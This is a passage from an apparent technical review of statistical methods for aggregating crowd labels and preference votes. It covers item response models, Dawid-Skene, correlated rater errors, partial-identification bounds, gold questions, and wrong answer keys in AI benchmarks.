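In practice, negative discrimination is a sign of a wrong key. *β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) fitted a model that allows negative discrimination to the outputs of machine-learning classifiers. Most of the items with negative discrimination had wrong labels, and when no labels were wrong, no item had negative discrimination. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Rodriguez and colleagues that also found a correlation between negative discrimination and labeling errors. Even with a key, a confident correct response does not determine the sign of an item's discrimination. *β⁴-IRT* (2023) points out that the response could come from an able respondent if the discrimination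 is positive, or from a weak one if it is negative.

The largest check of this kind used language model benchmarks. Under the one-parameter model, success on any item should correlate positively with success on every other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looked for items that broke this rule in nine benchmarks, using the results of 40 to 91 models on each. Reviewers then checked the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark and found real flaws in up to 84% of them, depending on the benchmark. In one medical question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found items with poor discrimination even in MMLU-PRO, which experts had reviewed.

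Negative discrimination can have causes other than a wrong key. In a separate review of 100 grade-school mathematics questions, Truong and colleagues found about 30 faulty ones, and nearly all the faults were in the automatic grading. On a question about popsicles, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Another item was a prompt for a story about a scheming "bird", slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better than models that used the slang meaning. Negative discrimination is therefore a reason to inspect an item. Detecting it takes many varied test takers, but a typical preference pair has only a few raters. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training tend to make the same errors.

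All of these studies had an answer key that could be wrong. Without a key, "the fluent answer is right and abler raters do worse" and "the other answer is right and abler raters do better" predict exactly the same votes, so a model can't estimate both the right answer and the sign of the discrimination. Wullschleger and colleagues therefore allow only positive discrimination, which assumes that abler raters tend to give the right answer. As a result, their model can't report a negative value as a warning. If abler raters reject the provisional answer, the fit must either switch to the other answer or push the discrimination towards zero, which makes the item look uninformative. With three to ten votes on an item, as in five of their six datasets, there is little evidence to force a switch. The estimates of who is abler also depend on the provisional answers.

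### Gains on simulated and real labels

Whitehill and colleagues compared GLAD, which models item difficulty, with simpler methods in a simulation of 50 raters and 1,000 images. Every rater was right on the easy half of the images. On the hard half, good raters were 95% accurate and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for the majority vote. The paper reports 25 good raters for each bad one, but the majority vote of such a crowd would hardly ever be wrong. With 25 bad raters for each good one, the majority vote would be wrong about as often as reported, so the ratio in the paper is probably backwards.

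Dawid-Skene has difficulty here because it averages each rater's accuracy over easy and hard images. A bad rater looks 77% accurate overall and a good one 97.5%, so a good rater's vote counts about three times as much as a bad rater's. On the hard images it should count about 18 times as much. But the simulation contained no images that misled people, since even the bad raters were slightly better than chance on every image.

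The gains are smaller on real labels. Whitehill and colleagues asked online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, a judgment that is hard even for trained experts. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 125 photographs, while the majority vote agreed with them on 115. Labeling every smile as merely social would have matched the experts on 102.

Bachrach and colleagues used an intelligence test with 60 items and eight options per item. Their model inferred 46 of the answers correctly from the responses of 120 people, fewer than the 50 that the best individual got right. They attribute the errors to items so difficult that few people could answer them. Tempting wrong options could also explain some of the errors, since the model assumes that people either know the answer or guess. They also tested the model on 369 judgments of whether a search result was relevant.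 The majority vote was right on 206 of them (56%), barely better than a coin toss, and the model was right on 210, so modeling difficulty made almost no difference.

The six-dataset study by Wullschleger and colleagues, cited in the previous section, covers the standard models most thoroughly. They fitted each model twice, once with the expert-confirmed answers and once without, and measured how closely the two sets of estimates agreed. The ability estimates agreed well on five datasets, so a developer can usually learn raters' relative competence almost as well without the confirmed answers. The estimates of difficulty were less reliable, those of discrimination were less reliable still on average, and the guessing floor was the hardest to recover.

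The exception for ability was CIFAR10N, the small photographs with three labels each. A likely cause is the small number of labels per photograph. CIFAR10N's raters also differ little in accuracy, which leaves little for a model to detect, but raters differ just as little on CIFAR10H, where the models recovered ability well with about 51 labels per photograph.

Item response models had the best F1 on four of the six datasets, but they beat the best older method by only 0.001 to 0.003, and the best result could come from any of six variants. Three variants combined item difficulty with confusion matrices, which helped most on Dopanim, a dataset of look-alike animals. Adding the matrices to the one-parameter model raised its F1 on Dopanim from 0.825 to 0.846, just above Dawid-Skene's 0.843.

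The majority vote was correct on most items in all six datasets, ranging from 69.7% (music) to 99.2% (CIFAR10H), so the provisional answers were always a good starting point. None of the datasets covers the case where the majority is wrong on most items.

An appendix to the study tests "adversarial" raters, simulated on Dopanim by replacing the labels of up to half the raters with species drawn at random. Dawid-Skene did better when there were few such raters, and the item response models did better when there were more. Random labels are spread over 15 species, so they rarely form a majority for one wrong answer. Whitehill and colleagues ran a harsher test. They added up to 750 labels that tended to be the opposite of the truth to their 3,572 real ones, so the hostile labels were always less than a fifth of the total. GLAD gave the raters behind these labels negative ability and reversed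 their votes, while the majority vote's accuracy fell steeply.

### Better predictions of votes

GLAD and the standard item response models give each rater a single ability, so they can't represent a dentist who rarely raises a false alarm but misses many cavities. Singer and colleagues give each rater a separate ability for each true answer. On 33 datasets, their model consistently found the largest share of the items in the rarest class. That would be useful if only a few of the chatbot answers under review were broken.

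In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) combined sensitivity and specificity with the three-parameter model. They compared seven versions on two datasets: about 4,000 dental X-rays that five dentists had checked for cavities, and about 3,000 sentence pairs for which nearly 200 online workers had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. For each version, they checked whether data simulated from the fitted model resembled the real votes and how well the model predicted a vote left out of the fit.

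The two-parameter version with sensitivity and specificity predicted best on both datasets, ahead of Dawid-Skene, which predicted too many items with split votes. This makes sense if some cavities are obvious to all five dentists and others to almost none, since Dawid-Skene gives each dentist the same chance of spotting every cavity. Adding a guessing floor did not help. On the online workers' labels, none of the models fully reproduced the pattern of ratings, which Han and colleagues attributed to the small number of labels per worker and the larger share of careless ones.

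Han and colleagues remove the label-flip symmetry by requiring every rater's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which excludes anyone who is worse than chance. They argue that such raters are unrealistic in ordinary crowdsourcing. It is plausible that malicious raters are rare, but well-meaning raters who share a false belief can also do worse than chance on the questions it affects. If most raters on a task were like that, the constraint would exclude the true solution and keep the one with the labels flipped. Han and colleagues' tests would not reveal the mistake, because they measure only how well a model predicts votes.

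## What happens to the estimates when most raters share a mistake?

A model can predict the votes perfectly and still give wrong estimates of who is competent. This happens when most raters do well on most items but choose the same wrong answer on each of the others.

### A crowd that is right on four items in five

Suppose raters judge which of two answers to a programming question works, and the correct answer is on the left half the time. On 80% of the items, each lay rater is right 90% of the time. The other 20% are misleading items, like the file upload question, on which a polished wrong answer attracts nearly everyone and each lay rater is right only 10% of the time. Misleading items are equally common whichever side the correct answer is on, and within each kind of item the raters err independently. A lay rater's true accuracy is therefore

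0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The popular answer is the one that lay raters tend to choose. It is correct on ordinary items and wrong on misleading ones. On both kinds, each lay rater chooses it with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and it is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The votes therefore have exactly the same distribution as votes from independent raters who are 90% accurate.

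Any two lay raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the items. The three-rater formula then gives c² = 0.64, so c is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.90. Dawid-Skene will estimate every lay rater's accuracy as 0.90, however many items they label. A test of fit can't detect the shared mistake because it compares the predicted and observed vote patterns, which are identical here. For example, five lay raters are unanimous on 59% of the items in both the predicted and observed votes.

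With five lay raters, the majority chooses the popular answer on 99.14% of the items, so a developer who trusts the fitted model will expect the majority vote to be right 99% of the time. The majority vote's real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9914 + 0.2 × 0.0086 = 0.7949, or 79%. Adding more lay raters raises this toward 80% but never above it. When all five agree, the model gives their answer a probability of 99.998%, but they are right 80% of the time.

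Suppose the developer now adds an expert who is right 95% of the time on both kinds of item and errs independently of the lay raters. The expert chooses the popular answer on

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

of the items, so the model scores the expert at 0.77, below the lay raters. The expert rejects the popular answer on the other 23%. These consist of ordinary items that the expert got wrong (4% of all items) and misleading items that the expert got right (19%), and the model counts them all as errors. The fit is still perfect, because once the popular answer is fixed, the lay votes reveal nothing about whether the item is misleading.

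In the weighted vote, each lay rater has a weight of 2.20 and the expert has a weight of 1.21. The expert can't overturn even a three-to-two majority, so hiring the expert changes none of the inferred answers. Following the expert alone would have been right 95% of the time.

The same votes are consistent with many other combinations of accuracies, depending on how many items are misleading. If the expert is equally accurate on both kinds of item, each row of this table predicts exactly the same votes:

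| Misleading items | Lay rater's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Accuracy of five lay raters' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 23% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Dawid-Skene returns the top row because its assumptions don't allow for misleading items. If even 10% of items are misleading, the expert is the better rater. The usual assumption that most raters beat chance rules out the label-flipped solution, but it doesn't help here because the lay raters beat chance overall in every row.

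The match is exact only because lay raters agree with each other as often on misleading items as on ordinary ones. If they were right on 30% of the misleading items, they would disagree more often on those items, and with enough raters a test could detect two kinds of item. But raters who are right 30% of the time produce the same pattern of disagreement as raters who are right 70% of the time, so the test could not show whether the majority was right on the items with more disagreement.

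### The answer that raters converge on

Medical statisticians have the same problem with diagnostic tests. They call these models latent class models because each patient's true class, ill or healthy, is hidden. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, distinguishes the true class from the class the model constructs to explain the agreement among the tests. In the example above, the constructed class is the popular answer.

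Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, Spencer gives two conditions under which the model's error rates can't be higher than the true ones. Raters must do no worse than chance when scored against the constructed class, and their votes must depend on the truth only through that class. Lay raters in the example meet both conditions. Their true error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the model's estimate is 0.10. The expert breaks the second condition by recognizing the correct answer even when it is unpopular, and the model overestimates the expert's error rate as 0.23 when the true rate is 0.05.

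Spencer describes a survey in which Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades, using three wordings of the question, and checked the replies against the university's records. With two of the wordings, about a quarter of the graduates who had received a D or an F failed to report it. A latent class model fitted to the replies alone estimated these rates at 2% and 1%. Anyone who hides a bad grade has a reason to hide it each time, and the model could not distinguish graduates who consistently denied a bad grade from those who never received one.

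*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) examines three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true condition was known. The tests gave false alarms for 40%, 36% and 54% of the people with normal hearing, but the latent class model's estimates were 13%, 13% and 31%. They missed 34%, 38% and 25% of the people with impaired hearing, compared with estimates of 16%, 24% and 10%. Formulas that Pepe and Janes derived for the estimates show why they were too low. The model assumes that all agreement between tests comes from the hidden condition, so tests that err together look accurate. Diagnosing everyone by two tests out of three, as the fitted model suggested, would have mislabeled 42% of the people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

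Errors are not always correlated. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a gene variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods and argues that independence can be a reasonable assumption. That assumption is more plausible for different laboratory methods than for raters who have all read the same persuasive paragraph. However, the study looked for correlation by checking whether a model that allowed it fitted the results better, and fit is not a reliable guide to whether errors are correlated.

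### Equal fit, different accuracies

With three raters, the model has as many unknowns as there are frequencies, and Pepe and Janes note that this makes it impossible to test independence. With four raters, there are 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, so a test is possible.

Estimates may still be unreliable when the model allows raters to share mistakes. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, studied models that allow tests to err together in different ways. They showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence biases the estimated accuracies, and that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not identify the right one. As Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) summarize the result in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, models with different forms of dependence can fit equally well but give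 different accuracies. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reviews later simulations that confirmed this and reports that the forms are hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. In preference data, raters take the place of tests, and few pairs have as many as ten raters.

Adding a second expert to the worked example shows how this can happen. The two experts agree with each other on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the items. If the popular answer were always right and the experts erred independently, they would agree on only 0.77² + 0.23² = 65%. A test of fit will now object, but there are two ways to repair the model:

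- The lay raters share a mistake on 20% of the items. The experts are 95% accurate and the lay raters 74%.
- The experts share a mistake on 20% of the items. The experts are 77% accurate and the lay raters 90%.

Both versions predict exactly the same votes. If two raters agree with each other unusually often, and against everyone else, a developer could reasonably suspect them of copying.

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) found that standard checks for correlated errors often flag the wrong tests. They simulated 504,000 datasets, each with four tests, two of which erred together among people with the disease. They then fitted the independence model and applied three common checks. The checks detected a poor overall fit in 65 to 74% of cases, but flagged the correct pair in only 10 to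 12%. In 50 to 65% of cases they flagged the other two tests, whose errors were independent. A likely reason is that the model's estimate of who has the disease follows the shared answers of the correlated pair. The two independent tests then agree more often than the model predicts, because both respond to the actual disease.

The model overestimated the correlated tests' sensitivity by 9 percentage points in the median case and by about 40 points in the worst few percent of cases. Collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of bias.

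### Bounds that survive without independence

Without the independence assumption or a replacement for it, the votes can't even determine what share of answers is correct. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for labels produced by language models, but the argument applies to any raters. The votes might have the same distribution for correct and incorrect answers, in which case they carry no information about correctness, so the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that correct answers receive at least as many favorable votes doesn't help, because the two distributions could still be equal.

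Outside knowledge about accuracy does help. Suppose raters mark 60% of chatbot answers as correct. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then

0.60 = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

θ = (0.60 + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the developer knows only that sensitivity and specificity are each between 0.7 and 0.9. The estimate is lowest when sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, which gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50. It is highest when sensitivity is 0.7 and specificity is 0.9, which gives 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The true share lies between these two values. If the developer knows only the lower limits of 0.7, the range widens to between 0.43 and 0.86. Such a range is called a partial identification result because even unlimited data would not narrow it to a single value.

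Neither calculation assumes anything about how raters' errors are related, but both assume that the limits hold for the items in question. In the worked example, the lay raters' sensitivity and specificity are both 0.74, so a lower limit of 0.7 is correct. If 30% of the items were misleading, sensitivity and specificity would both be 0.66, below the limit, and the range could exclude the true value. The limits have to come from a source other than the votes, such as a sample that experts have checked.

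Chen and colleagues apply their bounds to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts judged 65% to be toxic. They calculate bounds only for the AI labelers, but they also list the error rates of three human raters. Putting those rates into their formula gives a range of 54% to 68%, which contains the true share. No single rater gives a range this narrow, because one rater provides the lower bound and another the upper. Chen and colleagues therefore advise recording who gave which label. For the AI labelers, storing only the number of votes nearly doubled the width of the range.

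By similar reasoning, if a reference is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no items, a rater's accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the rater's agreement with the reference. In the worked example, a lay rater agrees with the expert on 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 71.6% of the items. A developer who knows that the expert is 95% accurate can conclude that the lay rater's accuracy is between 67% and 77%. That range contains the true value of 74% and excludes the Dawid-Skene estimate of 90%.

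Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible bounds of this kind for medical tests. A rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory test found. If the laboratory test itself misses 10% of infections and never gives a false alarm, the rapid test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%. It reaches 23.9% if the rapid test also misses every infection that the laboratory test misses (1 − 0.9 × 0.846 = 0.239). Obradović shows that the bounds can narrow if the two tests are known to make the same errors more often than not.

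### Modeling the shared mistake

Statisticians have also tried to keep exact estimates by modeling how raters err together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model in which each pair of raters has its own tendency to vote alike, which may depend on the true answer. They prove that methods that assume independent raters can keep making errors however many raters vote, even if each rater is better than chance. In their example, most raters usually vote yes on items whose true answer is yes, but sometimes most of them vote no together. If the true answer is yes for half of the items and most raters vote no on 20% of those, the error rate of a vote that assumes independence approaches 10% as raters are added.

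Their model can avoid these errors because the crowd in their example agrees strongly on yes items, whichever answer it favors, and only mildly on no items. A near-unanimous "no" therefore indicates that the true answer is yes. This works only if the pattern of agreement differs between shared mistakes and correct answers. In the worked example, lay raters agree equally strongly when right and when wrong, so even a model given the exact correlations would choose the popular answer on every item with only lay votes. However, its confidence in a unanimous vote would be 80% instead of 99.998%.

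Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested their model on the votes of AI judges, where it was 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a weighted vote on three tasks. For one of these tasks, judging whether comments are toxic, the answer key was a majority vote of human raters, so any mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct.

A model that allows for correlation can also do worse than one that ignores it. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares the independence model with two alternatives in simulations of medical tests. The first alternative assumes that a single hidden trait of each patient, such as the severity of the disease, affects all the tests. It sometimes did worse than the independence model when the correlations varied widely between pairs of tests. The second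 estimates a separate correlation for each pair, once for ill patients and once for healthy ones, and it performed best overall. But with four tests it has 21 unknowns and the data provide only 15 independent frequencies, so it also needs prior assumptions, for example that all the correlations are positive.

Another approach sorts raters into groups with similar error rates. In *Peerannot*, Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024) simulated six teachers and 24 students who labeled 200 items with five possible answers. Each student had the same confusion matrix as one of the teachers. The majority vote was right on 71% of the items, Dawid-Skene on 75.5% and the best version with grouped raters on 81.5%. Each simulated student answered independently given the true answer, so students of the same teacher made the same kinds of error without tending to make them on the same items. The simulation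 therefore doesn't break conditional independence, although Lefort and colleagues call the mistakes correlated. Grouping probably helped because it required 10 confusion matrices instead of 30.

A developer can also group raters who fail on the same items, assuming that errors are independent between groups. Each group then counts as roughly one rater, and at least three groups are needed. With one group of lay raters and one of experts, a large panel of experts would agree with the popular answer on about 80% of the items. This could mean that the experts are nearly always right and the crowd is right 80% of the time, or the reverse. A third group would show which is true only if its members didn't share the lay raters' mistake, which is hard to arrange if everyone finds the same polished answer convincing.

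The remaining approach uses features of the items, such as the length or style of an answer. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) analyzes a correction that doesn't require independence but does require the developer to know a rater's error rates. Among items with the same features, the developer can then calculate how often the left answer is correct from the rater's share of "left" votes. But for a given true answer, the error rates must not depend on the features, and polish violates this condition. Suppose the left answer is correct on 70% of a set of misleading items, and lay raters choose the correct answer on only 10% of such items. They will choose the left answer on 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of them. If the developer uses their average error rate of 26%, the correction gives an estimate of (0.34 − 0.26) / (0.74 − 0.26), or 17%, instead of 70%.

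The developer could use separate error rates for polished answers, but would have to learn them from a source other than the votes. When the error rates are unknown, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* also requires the developer to specify at least one informative rater, who is more likely to give an answer when it is true than when it is false. For misleading items, this rater must do better than chance on those items specifically, and the developer can't tell from the votes who does.

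## How much can questions with known answers reveal?

Votes alone can't show how often raters fall for polished wrong answers, so the developer needs gold questions, whose answers come from another source. A rater's score on them requires no assumption about how raters' errors are related, but it depends on which questions the developer chose and whether the answer key is right.

### Quizzes, hidden checks and low scores

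*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) reports that raters on crowdsourcing platforms often start with a quiz consisting only of gold questions, and only those who reach a set accuracy get the job. The requester then hides more gold questions among the ordinary ones and removes raters who score badly on them. For preference data, the file upload pair could be a gold question once someone has tried both fixes and found that only the short one works.

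Removing a rater usually means deleting all of their answers and paying others to redo the work. Deleting 500 labels from a rater who is 74% accurate discards about 370 correct ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists retraining the rater and filtering out only the low-quality data as milder responses. The developer can also keep every answer and use the weighted vote described earlier, taking each rater's accuracy from their gold score. A score of 0.74 gives a weight of 1.05, and 0.95 gives 2.94. Gold questions have to come from pairs in which one response is better as a matter of fact, not taste.

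### How many gold questions are enough?

If a rater's true accuracy is p, a score on n gold questions has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If a rater with an accuracy of 0.74 answers 50 gold questions, the margin of error is 0.12, so the interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.86. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 300 questions. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 80%, this rater passes 21% of the time, and a better rater with an accuracy of 0.85 fails 12% of the time. Someone who guesses will almost never pass. Fifty questions are enough to catch random clicking but too few to rank competent raters.

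Every gold question also takes up time that the rater could have spent on ordinary items. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out which split gives the most accurate final answers. In their simplest model, raters estimate quantities such as prices, and rater j's answer to item i is

x_ij = μ_i + b_j + noise,

where μ_i is the true value and b_j is the rater's personal bias. The developer estimates each bias from k gold questions, subtracts it from the rater's other answers and averages the results. If r raters answer each ordinary item and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error is

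(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k).

More gold questions reduce the second factor, but they also reduce r, because a rater with time for ℓ questions answers only ℓ − k ordinary ones if k of them are gold. The best k is close to √ℓ. For 100 questions it is 9, which makes the error 22% higher than if the developer had known the biases in advance and used no gold questions. With 1 or 50 gold questions, the error is double that baseline, but any number from 5 to 15 keeps the error within 4% of its minimum. If raters also differ in how noisy they are, the best number rises to about 15.

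These numbers minimize the error in the final answers but are far too small for judging individual raters. With nine yes-or-no gold questions, the margin of error for the 74% rater would be 29 percentage points.

A developer who fits the gold and ordinary items together, holding the known answers fixed, needs fewer gold questions. In the Dawid-Skene model, this means setting q_i to 1 for the known answer. The ordinary items then also help to estimate each rater's bias, and the best number of gold questions falls to about ℓ / √N, where N is the number of ordinary items. This formula assumes as many raters as items. With ℓ = 100 questions per rater and N = 400 items, it gives 5, and for very large N the best number is 1. The developer still needs one gold question because, without it, raising every bias and lowering every true value by the same amount would fit the answers equally well.

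Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derived these rules for numerical estimates with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, so the exact numbers don't carry over to choices between two responses. Joint fitting is also less accurate when the model is wrong. In one simulation, they gave the raters biases but fitted a model that assumed none. Joint fitting then needed almost half of each rater's questions to be gold, and it still produced larger errors than scoring raters on gold alone.

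The misleading items from the previous section can still inflate a rater's estimated competence when some answers are known. Suppose a lay rater labels 1,000 items, including 50 gold questions drawn at random, and gets 74% of the gold questions right. On the other 950, Dawid-Skene treats the popular answer as correct and estimates the rater's accuracy at 90%. The joint estimate is 0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.89, because the ordinary items outnumber the gold questions 19 to 1. Scoring the rater on the gold questions alone gives a noisier estimate, but it is centered on the rater's true accuracy.

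In one of Liu, Steyvers and Ihler's experiments with real data, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household products, and all of them tended to guess too low. From the answers alone, no one could have told whether the students were guessing too low or the products were just cheaper. The gold questions revealed the bias because the researchers had drawn them at random from the same 80 products.

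### Clear answers leave out misleading items

Developers usually choose gold questions because the answers are clear. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) give a good reason for this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. If opinion on a pair splits evenly, a rater's choice doesn't show whether the rater was thinking or clicking at random. Liu and colleagues also want gold questions to resemble ordinary ones, but the clearest pairs in a dataset are by definition unusual.

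Liu, Cai and colleagues pick the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They take this as confirmation that the model recovers the true labels. But a reward model predicts what raters prefer, so it would also agree with them when nearly everyone prefers a polished wrong answer. Such a pair enters the gold set with the wrong answer marked as correct if the model is certain about it, and is left out otherwise. The researchers suggest that experts filter the candidates, which could remove the wrong keys but would not restore the missing pairs.

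The worked example, in which a fifth of the items are misleading, shows how much the choice of gold questions matters. The table gives the expected scores for four ways of building the gold set.

| Gold set | Lay rater's score | Expert's score | Score of five lay raters' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items only | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random items, but adjudicators drop half of the misleading ones | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
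| Random items, all kept and correctly keyed | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Random items, with the popular answer as the key | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

If the developer tests raters only on clear questions, it certifies raters who fail on nearly every misleading one. Fifty clear questions give an interval of 0.82 to 0.98, which excludes the true accuracy of 0.74. Five hundred narrow the interval to 0.87 to 0.93, so adding more clear questions makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

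The developer can fix this by drawing the gold items at random from the real work and having independent adjudicators settle every one. The adjudicators should not see the raters' votes, and they need more time, knowledge or tools than the raters had. For a programming question, they can run the code. The developer must also keep the items that are hard to settle, because misleading items are probably overrepresented among them. If the adjudicators fall for the same answers as the crowd, the scores are exactly the Dawid-Skene estimates from the previous section, as the last row shows.

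A random gold set can also be used to score the voting rule itself. On 50 random items, the lay majority would be right about 79% of the time, with an interval of 68% to 91%, which is narrow enough to reject the 99% that Dawid-Skene predicts. This check is still needed when individual accuracies are well estimated. Even with weights based on the true accuracies, a lay majority of four to one outvotes the expert, with a combined weight of 3.14 against 2.94. The weighted vote is right 81% of the time, compared with 95% for the expert alone.

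### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys for expert-level questions contain more errors than one might expect. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher hours to solve. In May 2026, its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, announced on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, fixing 135 problems and removing 12.

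Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical" and reported that correcting them raised AI models' scores across the board but left the rankings similar. A wrong answer key marks nearly everyone wrong when the answer is a long formula, but on a gold question with only two options it marks the mistaken raters right and the competent ones wrong, so it can reverse their ranking.

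Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions for testing AI models, had similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check each question and its answer, ran several AI models on it eight times, and left the decision to a second group of experts. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The revisions include repairs to explanations and formatting, so these figures do not show how many answers were wrong. But on the text questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or its answer, the tested models' accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Many of the models' apparent failures therefore came from faults in the exam. The unresolved questions suggest that, with random gold, even a careful panel may be unable to settle some of the items drawn.

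The way the exam was built probably made wrong keys more common. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question went to expert review only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions. A question with a wrong key will nearly always pass this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, they would account for about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, before expert review. A developer who picks gold questions because raters get them wrong also risks selecting questions with wrong keys.

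When most test takers disagree with the key, the item is worth checking again, but the disagreement doesn't show which side is right. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor examined the keys of medical exam questions, and a second AI reviewer tried to defend each key that the auditor had flagged. On 94 questions, none of twelve models gave the key's answer and at least eight agreed on the same alternative. The reviewer upheld the flag on 59 of these (63%), finding the key wrong, outdated or otherwise faulty. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) covers polls of students during lectures, with keys taken from the lecture transcripts. The class majority disagreed with the key on 90 polls, and a second reading corrected the key on 28 of them (31%). The second reading covered only those 90 polls, so it could not have found a wrong key that most of the class agreed with.

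If the key is wrong on a share e of two-option items, and its errors are unrelated to the rater's, a rater with accuracy p will score

s = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e.

With e = 0.05, a perfect rater scores 0.95, the expert about 0.91 and a lay rater 0.72. A developer who knows e can recover a rater's accuracy as p = (s − e) / (1 − 2e), a special case of the correction for imperfect human references in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). The correction makes the estimate worse when the key and the raters share mistakes. Suppose the key gives the popular wrong answer on a quarter of the misleading items, which is again 5% of all items. A lay rater then scores 0.78, and the correction raises this to 0.81, further from the rater's true accuracy of 0.74.

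### Planted errors

Developers can avoid some of the work of adjudication by creating the errors themselves. They take an answer that works, change one detail so that it fails, and ask raters to compare the two versions. In the correct reply to the file upload question, for example, they could replace the id with one that doesn't match the rest of the page. As long as the original works and the change breaks it, the answer key is correct. Developers can also produce many such pairs and choose which kinds of mistakes to test.

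A high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a rater will catch a model's own errors. Both versions of the file upload answer would be equally polished, so the pair tests whether a rater reads closely, whereas noticing that ChatGPT's actual reply addressed a different problem requires understanding what the user asked. A developer could come closer to the real case by planting an error in a polished answer and pairing it with a plain, correct one. But someone still has to think of each planted error, so the test leaves out mistakes that the developer doesn't know models make. Real errors may also be harder to spot because RLHF rewards responses that raters like, including wrong ones whose faults they missed.

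In an experiment with 90 online raters, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared their reward-model gold with artificial items that told the rater which option to select. For each kind, they measured how accurate raters were on the remaining pairs, comparing those who got every gold question right with those who missed at least one. The difference was larger with the reward-model gold. However, an explicit instruction is much easier to recognize than a planted bug, so planted errors might distinguish raters better than these items did.

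### Raters who adapt to the test

Gold questions work only while raters can't tell them apart from other questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows that raters who pool information can work out which questions are likely to be gold, because the gold set is small. Drawing new gold questions from the real work makes them harder to identify, but each one needs adjudication.

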